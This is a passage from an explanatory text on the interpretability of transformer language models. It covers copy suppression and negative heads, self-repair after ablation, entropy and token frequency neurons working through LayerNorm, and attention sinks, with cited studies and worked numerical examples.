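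McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to check the last two steps. They first assumed that the head attends to a single token, and calculated how it would change every logit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then assumed that the residual stream predicts a single token, and calculated which key vector the head's query would match best. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was that token's own key.

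A head that attended to earlier copies of the current token might also have passed the second test, because GPT-2 represents input and output tokens with the same matrix. To rule this out, the team replaced the predicted token in the query with a representation of a current token. The match became much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

The team also tested the account on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. It sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. A prediction counted as copy suppression if a token from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head ran, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens the head lowered most. Of the sampled predictions, 80% met all three conditions.

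### Where the figure of 76.9% comes from

McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head's effect remains when it can only suppress copying. For each token the head attended to, they kept only the part of the head's resulting output that lowers that same token's logit. They also kept only the contributions from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with averages.

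To compare the model's predictions before and after this change, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p_w \ln \frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

Let $\bar{D}_{\text{restricted}}$ be the average divergence from the normal model when the head can only suppress copying, and $\bar{D}_{\text{removed}}$ the average divergence when an average replaces the head's direct effect entirely. The share of the effect that copy suppression explains is

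$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{removed}}} = 0.769$$

The fully restricted head disturbed the predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect did, so the restriction preserved 76.9% of that effect. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it can use preserved 95.2%. For the 1% of predictions that depend most on the head, the full restriction preserved 88.1%.

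The figure doesn't mean that the head suppresses copying in 76.9% of texts. The experiment also didn't test every part of the explanation, because the restricted head kept its original attention weights for the tokens it could still use. McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act. By the definitions in the previous section, their short description of the head's effect is accurate, but their description of what triggers it is less complete.

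### Why some heads oppose the correct answer

Head 10.7 had already appeared in research on indirect object identification. In this task, a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small does this and found "name mover" heads that copy "Mary" to the output. They also found heads, including 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of "Mary". These became known as negative heads.

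Copy suppression explains the behavior of the negative heads. The name movers predict "Mary", which is a token in the context, so the negative heads attend to that token and lower the prediction, though not enough to change the model's first choice. Suppressing the name is always unhelpful in this task because copying it is always right. In ordinary text, copying is often wrong, and head 10.7 reduces the model's loss overall.

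Researchers had also found "anti-induction" heads. When a string of random tokens appears twice, these heads make the token that would continue the repetition less likely. In GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 scored highest both on this test and on suppressing names. Studying only one of these tasks could easily have led to too narrow a description of the head.

McDougall and colleagues offer several possible reasons why training produces copy suppression heads. The heads may correct the simple copying that earlier heads learn, or they may reduce overconfidence. Head 10.7 raises the entropy of the model's predictions and makes them less overconfident, but this could be a side effect. The heads might also compensate for GPT-2's use of one matrix for input and output tokens, which makes it prone to repeating the current token. That can't be the whole explanation, because the team also found copy suppression,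 though weaker, in Pythia models, which have separate matrices. In GPT-2 Medium, the test of attention weights picked out two of the three heads that most oppose the correct name.

These heads don't always correct earlier ones. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports copy suppression in small models that sort lists of numbers. In these models, the suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head and can't receive its output, so it can't be responding to the copying head's errors. The copying head contributes most to the prediction, and the suppressing head slightly modifies its effect.

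### Copying develops before suppression

If suppression corrects copying, it should appear later in training than copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked how three Pythia models performed on the Mary and John task during training. Early on, all three preferred "John", the repeated name, for a period. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name on only 32% of prompts, although its predictions of general text were still improving.

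By then, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name. The head that would later do most to suppress that name gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. After another 1,000 training steps, this had risen to 85% and the model was starting to recover. Unlike GPT-2's negative heads, which lower the prediction of the correct name in this task, this head helps by lowering the prediction of the wrong one.

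Dahiya and Blondin also copied the head's fully trained weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" rose from −0.75 to 0.85. Across the three model sizes, the largest with 1 billion parameters, this closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the final model. The head's weights therefore account for a substantial part of the recovery, but other components also contribute.

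This supports the view that suppression develops in response to copying, but doesn't prove it. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data might explain the order instead. They also tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B. In these models too, information about the repeated name was harmful early in training. It later became helpful in the GPT-2 models, OLMo and the Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. These tests don't establish that copying and suppressing heads are responsible for the effects.

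### What happens when a copying component is removed

Negative heads suppress predictions made by earlier heads, so when a researcher ablates those earlier heads, the negative heads have nothing to suppress and stop doing so. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components partly make up for the loss of an earlier one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name movers raise "Mary" relative to "John" by 3, negative heads lower it by 1, and some other heads raise it by 0.2, for a total of 2.2. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the total might fall by only 1, to 1.2, instead of by 3. This would happen if the negative heads then lowered "Mary" by only 0.2 and the other heads, which can also copy names, raised it by 1.4.

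| Component | Before ablation | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Negative heads | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Other copying heads | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Total | +2.2 | +1.2 | −1.0 |

In this example, self-repair restores 2 of the 3 units, and the negative heads provide 0.8 of those 2, or 40%. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main name movers in GPT-2 Small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 provided 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from "backup" heads, which normally attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, but copy it themselves when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what the backup heads respond to. Removing the direction for the predicted name from these heads' input had little effect on most of them.

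McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already seen self-repair in a much larger model. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), they ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed an attention layer that promoted the answer, a later attention layer often promoted it more strongly than before. They named this the Hydra effect.

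They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the model's top prediction, and lower it less when the attention layer that promoted it is ablated. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Its self-repair must therefore have a cause other than dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected.

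McGrath and colleagues note that these late MLP layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because they respond to the model's own calculation, as Smith's imagined loop counter would.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

Names and facts are narrow tests, and deleting a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on a broad sample of training text, using several model families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as

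$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If the direct effect drops by 0.5 but the logit drops by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. Even for the same head, it ranged from almost none on some tokens to enough on others to raise the correct logit above its value before the ablation.

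Some of the compensation came from the final normalization. Pythia-1B's last layer runs its attention heads and its MLP side by side, so only the normalization comes after those heads, yet removing them still did less damage than their direct effects implied. If the normalization divides by $S$ before the ablation and by $S'$ afterward, and $z$ is the original logit, then

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta \text{DE}$$

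Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, which makes $S'$ smaller than $S$ and enlarges everything that remains. For example, if the logit is 15, the loss in direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit drops by only 0.21. More than half of the loss disappears, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough indication.

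Another part came from neurons that had been lowering the prediction of the correct token and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons often accounted for much of this part. For over 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. But the neurons involved varied with the text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these neurons may be suppression neurons, each acting on its own group of tokens.

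It is unclear why models repair themselves, since their components are never ablated in normal use. Rushing and Nanda favor the idea that many components correct whatever error remains in the unfinished prediction in the residual stream, so removing one component leaves a larger error for later ones to correct. As evidence, some heads did less when the researchers added the heads' own output to their input, as if the task were already complete. But some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, don't seem to be repaired, so the idea can't cover every component.

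### Newer models correct themselves in normal operation

More recent research has found layers that oppose each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' vectors was about −0.2. This is large in magnitude, because two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the size in Llama 3.1 8B, would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

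To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input. Doubling the contribution made the second layer oppose it more. When they removed it completely, some layers began to write in the same direction as the missing contribution, which resembles self-repair. They warn that this may come from a separate mechanism, because the removal puts the model in a state that never arises in normal use.

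The second layer's correction was also selective. It almost exactly canceled some of the main directions in the first layer's output and strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this directly.

This process is probably different from the late suppression of tokens, because it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and is absent from the GPT-2 and Phi families, where Lad and colleagues found the late shift to suppression neurons. The detailed account of copy suppression comes from GPT-2, so it may leave out a kind of correction that is widespread in newer models.

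### Why a single ablation can be misleading

In the invented example, direct logit attribution shows the name movers raising the logit for "Mary" by 3, but ablating them lowers it by only 1. The first figure measures what the heads contribute when the model is working normally, and the second measures how much worse the model does without them. A small drop after an ablation may mean that a component hardly matters, or that later components have made up for its loss.

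A researcher can distinguish these cases by ablating several components together. Removing only the other copying heads in the example would lower the total by about 0.2, so adding the two separate results gives a combined importance of 1.2. If the researcher removed both groups at once and the negative heads again lowered "Mary" by 0.2, the total would fall from 2.2 to −0.2. That loss of 2.4 would be twice the sum of the separate results.

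Self-repair is less of a problem for researchers who only want to know which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and Rushing and Nanda argue that these still stand out when later layers restore part of their effect. Moderately important components are easier to misjudge. Rushing and Nanda recommend against replacing outputs with zero, which changes the length of the residual stream most, and suggest holding the final normalization fixed during an ablation. Another option is to block a component's influence along one route at a time.

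Ablating a negative head can improve the model's performance on a task, so a search that keeps only helpful components would leave negative heads out. The resulting circuit would assign "Mary" a higher probability than the full model does.

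## Components that set confidence and switch attention heads off

Suppression neurons and copy suppression lower the scores of particular tokens. Other components make the whole prediction more or less confident, or change how much an attention head adds to the residual stream, without favoring any particular token. Some of them have almost no direct effect on the logits, so researchers first noticed them by their unusual weights.

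### A neuron with large weights and no apparent use

Developers usually train models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably doing something useful. Gurnee and colleagues therefore examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 Medium. Most were uninteresting, but the output weights of the fifteenth largest had an effect on the logits that varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. This neuron, 23.945 (layer 23, neuron 945), is in the last layer, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it.

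Katz and Belinkov had noticed neurons like this in 2023 and speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the neuron, which they called an entropy neuron, acts through LayerNorm. They fixed its activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the number that LayerNorm divides by and raised the entropy of the prediction, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token.

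Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism in more detail. To find candidates in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, they computed

$$\text{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_w\left(\frac{u_w \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert u_w \rVert\, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}\right)$$

where the variance is over all tokens $w$ in the vocabulary. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output weights and a token's unembedding vector. If it is nearly the same for every token, the neuron adds about the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons that combined a low LogitVar with large output weights.

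### Directions that barely affect the logits

The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding turns them into 50,257 logits. With so many outputs, we might expect every direction in the stream to affect some token. Stolfo and colleagues checked this with a singular value decomposition, which finds 768 perpendicular directions $v_i$ and a singular value for each:

$$s_i = \lVert W_U v_i \rVert$$

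Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and the singular value $s_i$ measures how much the logits change in total when the residual stream moves one unit along $v_i$. The singular values drop to nearly zero after about the 755th direction. The remaining dozen or so directions form an effective null space, where a component can write a long vector with little direct effect on the logits.

The share of a neuron's output that lies in this space is

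$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the null-space directions. With 12 such directions out of 768, a random vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125, since $\sqrt{12/768} = 0.125$. The six entropy neurons write almost entirely inside the space, so their values are close to 1. Some SAE latents write there too.

Training leaves these directions nearly unused, which is surprising because the model could have used them to distinguish tokens. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout contributes, since it encourages a network to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. This shows that dropout enlarges the null space in one small model,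 but they did not test whether a larger null space produces more entropy neurons.

### How the neuron lowers confidence

Let $r$ be the length of the part of the final vector that affects the logits, and $c$ the length of the part in the null space. LayerNorm divides by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the length of the whole vector:

$$S \propto \sqrt{r^2 + c^2}$$

An entropy neuron increases $c$. This makes $S$ larger, and everything in the vector shrinks, including the part that determines the logits.

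In the earlier example, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome" have logits of 4, 2 and 0. If $c$ starts at zero and an entropy neuron raises it to $\sqrt{3}\,r$, then $S$ doubles, because $\sqrt{r^2 + 3r^2} = 2r$. The logits fall to 2, 1 and 0, which raises the entropy from about 0.44 to 0.83 nats without changing the ranking of the three cities.

The shrinkage isn't perfectly even, because LayerNorm adds a learned offset after the division, and the offset's contribution to the logits stays the same size. The neurons also write a little outside the null space.

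To shrink the logits in a normalized model, a component has to add something that lengthens the vector without contributing to the logits itself. Multiplying the whole stream by a number would not work, because the normalization divides the number out. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that scaling the final vector of Ouro, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, by anything from 0.1 to 10 barely changed the loss. In a similar model without the final normalization, the loss was very sensitive to the same scaling.

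Setting a model's "temperature" to 2 also halves every logit, since software divides the logits by the temperature before it picks a token. Raising the temperature always increases the entropy of a single prediction, unless the probabilities were already equal, but it doesn't always increase the entropy of a whole generated text. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a toy example with two tokens in which raising the temperature at each step lowers the entropy of the pair over part of the temperature range, because the model becomes more likely to choose a first token after which the second is nearly certain. An entropy neuron's effect on the next token therefore isn't enough to predict how varied the model's longer outputs will be.

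Lower confidence reduces the loss when the model is wrong. In the example, doubling $S$ raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the next word is "Paris", but lowers it from 2.14 to 1.41 if the next word is "Lyon". If the next word were always one of these two, doubling $S$ would reduce the average loss whenever "Paris" was correct less than about 74% of the time.

Stolfo and colleagues found that neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small, slightly increases the loss on tokens the model predicts correctly but prevents some of the largest losses. For instance, after the token "Mes" in one web page, the model confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss.

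### Separating the direct effect from the effect through LayerNorm

To test how much of a neuron's effect depends on the normalization, Stolfo and colleagues ablated it in two ways. Let $x$ be the final vector, $x^{-i}$ the same vector with neuron $i$ fixed at its average activation, and $\mathcal{L}(x, S)$ the loss when LayerNorm divides by $S$. The total and direct effects are

$$\mathrm{TE}_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(x, S_x) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i}, S_{x^{-i}})\big|$$

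$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(x, S_x) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i}, S_x)\big|$$

The total effect is the change in loss when the scale can respond to the ablation, and the direct effect is the change when the scale is held at its original value. The quantity $1 - \mathrm{DE}_i/\mathrm{TE}_i$ estimates the share of the total effect that passes through the scale. If ablation changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 with the scale held fixed, the share is 80%.

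On 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct and total effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

The team found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The same mechanism can also work in Llama 2, even though that model uses RMSNorm. The share of the neurons' effect that passes through the normalization scale was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. The explanation that these neurons write to the null space and change the scale is therefore much less complete for Pythia and Gemma.

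Large output weights may not be a general feature of these neurons either. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, searched five models for neurons with a low LogitVar and a high $\rho$. In GPT-2, the neurons they found had unusually large output weights. In Llama-3-8B, their output weights were smaller than those of other neurons in the layer, so a search that began with the largest weights would have missed these neurons.

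### When the text repeats itself

Models often become very confident when a passage repeats, because they can copy what came next the first time. Attention heads called induction heads do much of this copying. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head at a second A attends to the earlier B and raises B's logit.

Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each followed by a second copy of itself. In the second copy, the loss and entropy dropped sharply, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed considerably. The team then capped each neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first. Capping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident. In ordinary web text containing a repeated six-token phrase, the reduction was up to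 20%.

Another neuron, 11.2870, fires strongly only on the first few repeated tokens. When "Mr." appears again after "Mr. Smith", a model should not assign too high a probability to "Smith", since the text may mention someone else. Copying is safer after several more tokens have matched.

To test whether induction heads activate these neurons, the team forced the heads to put all their attention on the first token, which effectively switches them off. Switching off head 5.1 alone reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off heads 5.5 and 6.9 as well brought it close to its level in the first copy. Switching off other heads in layers 5 and 6 had little effect.

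The neuron might have been responding to the particular token that head 5.1 was copying, or to a more general signal that the text was repeating. The researchers tested this by replacing the head's output with its average over the second copy, which removes most information about individual tokens. The activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, which suggests the neuron was responding to the general signal.

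The same average output had little effect when the team inserted it during the first copy, so the signal from these heads isn't enough to activate the neuron. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads also seem to act indirectly, probably through MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and another head in the last layer, since their direct contribution to the activation often has the wrong sign. Researchers understand the effect of neuron 11.2378 well, but they understand only part of the circuit that activates it.

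### Taking LayerNorm away

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model that doesn't have it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the changing divisor in each normalization step with a fixed average, one step at a time, and kept training the model so it could adapt. The finished models predicted text almost as well as the originals, with a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher on a filtered test set. As a control, they gave the original models the same extra training but left LayerNorm in place.

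In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons ranked as the strongest entropy neurons in the original, the control and the version without LayerNorm. They still had large output weights and wrote mostly to the null space. Ablating all three in the original lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the control, and neither quantity changed measurably in the version without LayerNorm, a difference that the neurons' weights would not have revealed.

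The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53, and the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.019 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. Removing LayerNorm lowered entropy by about 12%, while ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in the original lowered it by just over 3%. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 2%. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the other components, which now receive inputs of more variable size, may also have become worse at handling uncertainty.

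Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons together in GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models, moved its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

Since neuron 11.2378 limits the model's confidence when it copies text, entropy neurons might affect whether a model repeats a false statement from its prompt. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where the answer "Italy" matches the prompt and "France" matches what the model learned in training. They fixed the entropy neurons at their average activation and recorded how many answers changed. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons from the last layer.

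Only 0.1% to 1.0% of answers changed, depending on the model. But the effect of the entropy neurons exceeded that of almost all the random sets in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and exceeded just over 90% of them in Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the one in the prompt after entropy neurons were ablated, with the average for random neurons in parentheses. The middle column covers answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's stored knowledge.

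| Model | Switched from some other answer | Switched from stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

In four of the five models, the ablation mostly made the model copy the prompt where it had previously given some other answer. Only Mistral-7B clearly switched from stored knowledge to the prompt. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons caused fewer switches from stored knowledge to the prompt than ablating random neurons did. The experiment therefore offers little support for the idea that entropy neurons keep false statements in the prompt from overriding what a model has learned.

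At least in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the changed answers must come from the small direct effect that the neurons still have on particular tokens, because rescaling alone can't produce them. The models always gave their most likely token, and dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which one is highest. Both models use RMSNorm, which adds no offset that could change the ranking.

The replacement value also matters. When Tighidet and colleagues set the neurons to three standard deviations above their average, instead of to the average itself, 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers changed.

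### Anti-entropy neurons and reversed effects

Gurnee and colleagues found a second neuron in GPT-2 Medium, 22.2882, whose output weights point roughly opposite to those of 23.945 (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising its activation reduced the LayerNorm scale and lowered the average entropy, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron. GPT-2 Small has an even more extreme pair.

An anti-entropy neuron can't work by adding length to an empty direction, because that would always increase the scale. It must cancel something that is already there. If the stream has a component $c$ along a null-space direction and a neuron adds $\delta$, the scale changes from

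$$\sqrt{r^2 + c^2} \quad \text{to} \quad \sqrt{r^2 + (c + \delta)^2}$$

Suppose that $r$ is 10 and $c$ is 6. A neuron that adds 4 to $c$ increases the length from 11.7 to 14.1, which makes the model less confident. A neuron that subtracts 4 from $c$ reduces the length to 10.2, which makes the model more confident.

If $c$ were −6, adding 4 would shorten the vector, and the neuron that normally lowers confidence would raise it. Gurnee and colleagues saw cases where increasing an entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and they concluded that the true mechanism may be more complicated than their account. A negative $c$ is one way this could happen, but nobody has shown that it explains those cases. When Stolfo and colleagues capped neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 on repeated text, the entropy rose slightly, so an "entropy neuron" doesn't always increase entropy.

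### Other sources of confidence

Entropy neurons are unlikely to be the only components that regulate confidence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes directions in post-trained models (those trained further after learning to predict text) that track how surprising the latest token was to the model. Steering toward high surprise increased the entropy of the next prediction, and steering toward low surprise decreased it. The experiment changed the residual stream throughout layers 0 to 39, so the effect could involve entropy neurons, many other components, or both.

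Entropy also differs from the confidence a model states in words, as when it writes that it is 90% sure of an answer. A model can put nearly all its probability on "90" as the next token and still be wrong about the question. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studied components that inflate this stated confidence. Steering the ten highest-ranked components brought the stated confidence of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and other models much closer to their accuracy. Stolfo and colleagues note that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence, and they studied it only in next-token prediction.

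### Neurons that shift predictions toward common or rare words

When a model's next-token prediction is uncertain, the model can fall back on how often each token occurs in general. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that predictions with higher entropy tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies in the training data. They then looked for neurons that control this closeness and called them token frequency neurons.

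If $p_w$ is a token's share of the training text, the frequency direction has one entry for each token:

$$v_w = \ln p_w - \mathrm{mean}(\ln p)$$

The entries of $v$ are positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, so adding a multiple of $v$ to the logits makes common tokens more likely, and subtracting it makes rare tokens more likely. To find neurons that act this way, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron and then restored the logits' original component along $v$. If this undid most of the ablation's effect, the neuron acted mainly through token frequency. The method resembles the test with a fixed LayerNorm scale, but these neurons do act directly on the logits. The researchers also found them in Pythia-1B and in GPT-2 Small, where they seemed less important than entropy neurons.

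The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues studied most closely, 23.417 in Pythia-410M, moves the model's prediction toward the overall token frequencies and makes the model less confident. Its output weights do this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. From this, the researchers infer that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

Suppose three tokens make up 70%, 20% and 10% of all text, and the model gives them probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Subtracting $0.4v$ from the logits changes these probabilities to about 84%, 12% and 4%. The most common token becomes less likely, and the prediction as a whole moves closer to the token frequencies.

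On repeated text, neuron 23.417 instead made the model more confident, as did two similar neurons. Capping any one of the three increased the entropy. This may be because the token to be copied is often rare, so suppressing common tokens removes alternatives to it. If so, "suppresses common tokens" would be a more reliable description of the neuron than "lowers confidence", which is accurate only for some texts.

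Later studies looked for neurons with a large influence on rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) followed Pythia models through training and found that a small group of these neurons gradually emerges, some boosting rare tokens and others suppressing them. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 XL and Pythia these neurons are scattered through the layer and don't form a separate module. Both studies selected neurons by how much ablating them changes the loss on rare tokens, so the neurons don't necessarily act along the frequency direction.

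### How a neuron switches off an attention head

Neurons can also control how much effect a later attention head has. Since a head must always attend to some token, heads with nothing useful to copy very often put most of their attention on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink.

The first token suits this purpose because it can't receive information from any later token. If every text begins with the same special marker, the vector that a head copies from it is always the same and carries no information about the text. This vector is also usually short. Gurnee and colleagues found that, for the median head in GPT-2 Medium, the average vector from other tokens was 19.4 times as long.

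Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the first token, 0.6 to a second token and 0.3 to a third. If the first token's share rises to 0.9, the other two drop to about 0.067 and 0.033. The head still attends to them in a 2 to 1 ratio, but it copies only one ninth as much from them.

A neuron can cause this shift by changing the head's query vector. If it adds $\delta$ to the attention score of the first token and nothing to the others, the softmax changes that token's weight from $a$ to $a'$ according to

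$$\frac{a'}{1 - a'} = e^{\delta}\,\frac{a}{1 - a}$$

Going from 0.1 to 0.9 takes a $\delta$ of about 4.4. To find neurons that might do this, Gurnee and colleagues scored every pair of a neuron and a later head:

$$h = (W_Q\, w_{\text{out}}) \cdot k_{\text{first}}$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces the head's queries, $k_{\text{first}}$ is the key vector of the first token, and $w_{\text{out}}$ has been scaled to length 1. A positive score suggests that the neuron increases attention to the first token and so deactivates the head. A negative score suggests that it activates the head.

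The score is only a prediction from the weights, and the neuron may change the scores of other tokens too. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used path ablation, which removes a component's contribution from the input of only one later component. They applied this to neuron 4.3594 and head 5.0 (layer 5, head 0), using tokens from the second half of each text. When they removed the neuron's positive activation, the head attended less to the first token and its output vector became longer, so the neuron had been partly switching the head off. Gurnee and colleagues give five more examples of neurons that activate or deactivate a head.

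This experiment shows how the neuron affects the head, but not why that effect is useful. To explain why, researchers would also need to know when neuron 4.3594 fires and what head 5.0 contributes at other times.

### Whether heads need the first token

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for attention sinks, using a task where a head must act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing. Any one-layer softmax model that makes almost no errors on this task must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token wherever the trigger is absent. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some of those positions. If ReLU replaces the softmax, the attention weights no longer have to sum to 1, and a model can solve the task perfectly without a sink.

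Real heads can behave much like the one in this task. One head in Llama 2 7B attends to many different tokens in computer code, but on Wikipedia text it attends almost only to the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating heads with high average attention to the first token has very little impact, especially in deeper layers. That fits the idea that these heads are switched off most of the time. But ranking heads by average importance can mislead, because a head that is needed only for code could look useless in a test that contains little code.

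In ordinary GPT-2 models, the first token's vector is close to ten times as long as other tokens' vectors. Baroni and colleagues found that this difference disappeared when they removed LayerNorm, but the share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55% to 45%. Most heads that use the first token as a sink evidently don't need its vector to be so long.

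Attention to the first token is a less reliable sign of an inactive head in newer models. Other tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation, can also serve as sinks. Some developers now add a gate on each head's output, or an extra learned sink that isn't a token, so that heads can do nothing without attending to the first token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that in DeepSeek-V4 the first token still receives much of the spare attention despite the learned sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports the same result from a test of a learned sink, which the developers left out of their final design.

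A sink may also carry information in some models. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process both images and text, cites recent evidence that the sink encodes global information and influences the output. Image patches can also act as sinks in these models, and the argument that the first token holds nothing about the text doesn't apply to a patch later in the input.

### Changing a scale instead of a word

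Entropy neurons and attention deactivation neurons both rely on a step that holds a total fixed. LayerNorm fixes the length of the stream's vector, so extra length in the null space leaves less for the logits. The softmax fixes the sum of the attention weights, so extra attention to the first token leaves less for the other tokens. In both cases, the added part has almost no direct effect, and the remaining parts all shrink by the same factor. Token frequency neurons don't work this way, because they change common and rare tokens by different amounts.

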